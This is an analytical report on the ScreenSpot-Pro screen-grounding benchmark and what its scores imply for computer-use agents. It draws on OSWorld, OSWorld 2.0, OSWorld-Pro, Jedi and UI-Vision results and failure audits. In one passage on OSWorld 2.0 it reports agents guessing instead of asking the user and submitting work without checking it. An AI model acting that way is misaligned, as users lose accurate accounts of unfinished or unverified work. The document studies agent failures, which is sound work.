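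Small differences would be hard to interpret even under identical settings. If the 1,581 items are a sample of all the instructions that people could write for such software, the 95% margin of error for a score of 85% is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,581) = 0.018,

or 1.8 points either way. Averaging several runs does not shrink this margin, because every run uses the same items. For a single program, with about 60 items, the margin is around nine points.

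When two models take the same test, only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Claude Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.2 by 1.6 points with Python, or about 25 items. If the two models disagreed on 150 items, luck alone would produce a gap of up to about 24 items in 95% of cases (1.96 × √150), so a lead of 25 would be just outside that range. If they disagreed on 200, the lead would be within the range expected from luck. The announcements give only total scores, so outsiders can't tell how often the models disagreed. Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.7 by 0.3 points with Python, or about five items, which is too small a gap to mean much.

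Opus 4.8 missed about 191 items when it could use Python. Zhou and colleagues' check gives an estimate of about 73 faulty items in the test. In the worst case, Opus 4.8 missed all of them, and they would account for 38% of its misses.

### Newer announcements leave the test out

Benchmark-tracking sites also list 85.4% for GPT-5.4 and 84.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.4 has no ScreenSpot-Pro score, and neither does the results table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). The figures may come from a competitor's comparison, such as Meta's, which covers both models and can include results from Meta's own test runs. Without knowing the test settings, we can't rank these figures with the scores above.

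Anthropic reported a ScreenSpot-Pro score for Opus 4.8 in May 2026 but dropped the test two months later. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 instead lists Chartography, BenchCAD, OSWorld 2.0 and GDP.pdf in the section on images and computer use. Google DeepMind also omits ScreenSpot-Pro from its Gemini 4 results, which include comparisons with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. It reports OSWorld-2.1 for computer use.

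Anthropic probably removed ScreenSpot-Pro partly because the best scores with Python were all between 86% and 88%, too close together to separate the leading models well. The removal was also part of a wider change, in which Anthropic dropped all four of the chart and figure tests that had appeared beside ScreenSpot-Pro in May and replaced OSWorld-Verified with a newer version.

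## What a high score says about completing computer tasks

A ScreenSpot-Pro item ends after one click on a still image, and the right control is always visible. A computer-use agent also has to work out the steps of a task, open menus to reach hidden controls, type and drag, check each result and undo its mistakes.

Small error rates add up over a long task. The best ScreenSpot-Pro scores are about 88%. If a task needs ten clicks, each click has an 88% chance of landing, and the agent can't recover from a miss, the chance that all ten land is

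0.88¹⁰ = 0.28,

or 28%. To get through 90% of such tasks, the agent would need to land about 99% of its clicks.

Real agents do better than this, partly because they can try again. If an agent detects every miss, no miss does any harm, and a second try also has an 88% chance of success, each click succeeds within two tries 98.6% of the time, and all ten succeed about 86% of the time. This estimate is optimistic because a model that can't interpret an icon will probably choose wrongly again.

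Agents can also act without clicking. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark paper by XLANG Lab and collaborators, reports that clicks made up 27.4% of several agents' actions during long tasks, terminal commands 24.7%, keyboard shortcuts 14.0% and waiting 13.9%. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, files and programming interfaces. Most controls in everyday software are also easier to hit than the ones in ScreenSpot-Pro.

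### How much better grounding helped

The clearest evidence that grounding matters comes from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a working desktop. A typical task takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. A program checks the computer's final state.

In *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained grounding models called Jedi on 4 million synthetic examples. They collected icons from websites and program files, generated sliders and other components from code, and took whole-screen layouts from design templates and real applications. They then paired Jedi with a general model that acted as the planner. At each step, the planner wrote a short instruction based on the screen, and Jedi turned it into a precise action.

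| Planner | Grounding model | OSWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | Aguvis-72B | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | Jedi-3B | 24.0% |
| GPT-4o | Jedi-7B | 27.0% |
| o3 | None | 23.0% |
| o3 | Jedi-7B | 51.0% |

Adding Jedi-7B raised the score from 23% to 51% when o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, was the planner. Xie and colleagues kept the agent simple so that better grounding would be the main difference. For o3, their results table doesn't include step limits or the spread between runs, but the 28-point gain is about 100 tasks, which is far too many to be due to chance.

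The planner mattered almost as much. With Jedi-7B in both cases, replacing GPT-4o with o3 added 24 points.

Some of Jedi's training screenshots came from earlier agents' runs on OSWorld, so part of the gain may come from having trained on those screens. Jedi might help less on programs missing from its training data. The 4 million examples may be more than necessary. Feizi and colleagues, in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, also used o3 as the planner on OSWorld, and their grounding models matched or beat models trained on much more data.

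Jedi-7B scored only 39.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 91.7% on the easier ScreenSpot-v2. If 39.5% of its clicks hit their targets, ten in a row would all do so about once in 11,000 attempts, yet the model helped o3 finish half of the OSWorld tasks. ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy is therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent's clicks hit their targets on ordinary screens.

The experiment also used o3, which could plan but was very bad at locating controls. Leading models now find most controls without a separate grounding model, so they have less to gain from better grounding.

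### What stops agents now

Scores on OSWorld have also risen. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of the benchmark. Several developers have reported above-human scores, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026), a paper on the speed of computer-use agents.

To find out why agents still fail, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They first checked the verdicts, and 23 were wrong. In 16 of those runs the agent had done the task but the checking program rejected its solution, and in seven the task itself was broken. Another five were unclear. That left 122 genuine failures, which the team sorted by the earliest error that doomed the run:

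| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checking results and reacting to them | 48 | 39.3% |
| Planning | 43 | 35.2% |
| Grounding | 9 | 7.4% |
| Other errors in carrying out a step | 8 | 6.6% |
| Unclear or outside these categories | 14 | 11.5% |

The most common single problem was repeating an action that had no effect, which accounted for 36 cases. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results".

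The audit may understate the role of grounding. If an agent misses a button and keeps clicking the same wrong spot, the sorting rule can classify the run as a failure to notice the result, even though it began with a misplaced click. The categories are also hard to apply. The two AI models that labeled all 150 runs agreed only moderately on causes, with a kappa of 0.41 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). People reviewed every run on which the models disagreed. Even so, planning and checking errors outnumber grounding errors by about ten to one, and relabeling a few runs would not reverse that. The age of the runs is a better reason for caution, since 93 of them come from a collection published in 2025.

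*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked newer models step by step on 305 tasks, averaging nine subgoals each, which the agent must complete in order. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, judges whether each step made progress, and it agrees with human judgments of whether a subgoal was completed 94.1% of the time. A task counts as complete if the agent achieves every subgoal that is possible. Claude Opus 5 completed 75.7% of the tasks, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score.

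| Model | Clicks that made progress | Drags and moves that made progress | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 74.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 41.9% | 38.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.7% | 51.6% | 32.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 28.9% |

The click column measures more than grounding, because an accurate click on the wrong control also makes no progress. But in runs by MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, Wang and colleagues often found clicks that missed their target, such as clicks beside the button that closes a window. Claude and GPT-5.6 models rarely made this mistake.

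Accurate clicking was not enough to complete tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B's click score was only about four points below GPT-5.6-Sol's, but it completed less than half as many tasks. Kimi K3 completed more tasks than Qwen 3.8 27B with half the click score, although its figures are harder to compare because it may combine several actions into one step. The differences in completed tasks among the top four models are too small to rank them with confidence, since two points is about six tasks.

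ScreenSpot-Pro doesn't test dragging. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the ScreenSpot-Pro score with Python barely changed, while the share of useful drags and moves rose from 41.0% to 74.3%. *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* found that a small fraction of complex interactions caused a disproportionate share of advanced models' failures.

### Long workflows

The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as those in the original OSWorld. In one of the 108 tasks, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the rules in a PDF, matching receipts to bank charges, finding employee details in an old report, and filling in a form on an outdated website. A new email can change the task while the agent is working.

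In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, a gap of only about eight tasks. Both score 87.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro when they can use Python or cropping, and both completed far fewer OSWorld 2.0 tasks than a reader might expect from that score.

The agents usually completed part of a task. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit. In the expense task, Claude Opus 4.7 retained much of the evidence but had lost the exact daily allowance and attachment details by the time it submitted the claim. The agents also missed messages that arrived during a task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors. None of the models in the paper's comparison by task length completed any of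 the longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes.

Some of these failures did involve pointing, but of a kind that a still image can't test. In a travel-booking task, a pop-up advertisement moved around the screen. The agent correctly located the close button in its screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked.

### Weak points of the test, and two alternatives

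The ScreenSpot-Pro items have been public since January 2025, so later models could have been trained on them, and a high score alone can't rule this out. Models score higher when they can use Python to enlarge the image. This is weak evidence against simple memorization, because a model that had memorized the target locations would gain little from enlarging the image. A better check would use the same instructions on new screenshots, with the windows and toolbars in different places.

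ScreenSpot-Pro's two-monitor images and lack of display scaling make many controls smaller than most users would see them. Xie and colleagues are therefore partly right to object that the test is hard in part because of "extreme resolutions that rarely occur in typical computing environments". However, the most common screenshot size in the test is ordinary for a professional's monitor.

Two other grounding benchmarks cover skills that ScreenSpot-Pro omits:

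| | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Professional software, mostly large screens | Agents' runs on OSWorld, at 720p and 1080p | 83 open-source desktop programs |
| Grounding items | 1,581 | 564 | 5,479, plus 311 on layout |
| Main additions | | Impossible instructions, precise text selection, reworded instructions | Positions relative to other controls, groups of controls, next actions |

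Each item in OSWorld-G, which Xie and colleagues built alongside Jedi, has a second version of its instruction that requires no knowledge of the software. For example, "Open the filter function for search settings" becomes an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. The rewording raised Jedi-7B's score from 54.1% to 63.8%, so about a fifth of its misses came from a lack of software knowledge. ScreenSpot-Pro has no such pairs, so it is harder to tell whether a miss comes from that or from poor pointing.

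OSWorld-G also includes 54 instructions that the model should refuse, such as one to open Firefox when no Firefox icon is on the screen. Jedi-7B refused four of them, although its training data included more than 2.6 million mismatched pairs of instructions and screenshots. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, refusing 21, and most models refused none. ScreenSpot-Pro doesn't penalize a model for always clicking somewhere, because every target exists, but in real use such a model may click something harmful. OSWorld-Pro also includes impossible subgoals, on which Claude Opus 5 took an average of 9.5 steps and Claude Sonnet 5 took 39.8.

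*UI-Vision* (Nayak, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models understand how a screen is laid out. In some items, the model must find the control directly above or beside a named one. UI-TARS-72B, a large grounding model from ByteDance, found 31.4% of controls from a simple description but only 14.7% from their position relative to another control. In another task, the model must draw a box around a group of related controls, such as the formatting tools.

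UI-Vision also includes a test closer to an agent's work. The model receives a goal, the current screenshot and the earlier actions, and predicts the next action, which may be a click, a drag or typing. UI-TARS got 19.7% of the clicks right, and every model had trouble with drags. But each step is scored separately against a recorded human demonstration, so a model's mistakes don't affect later steps.
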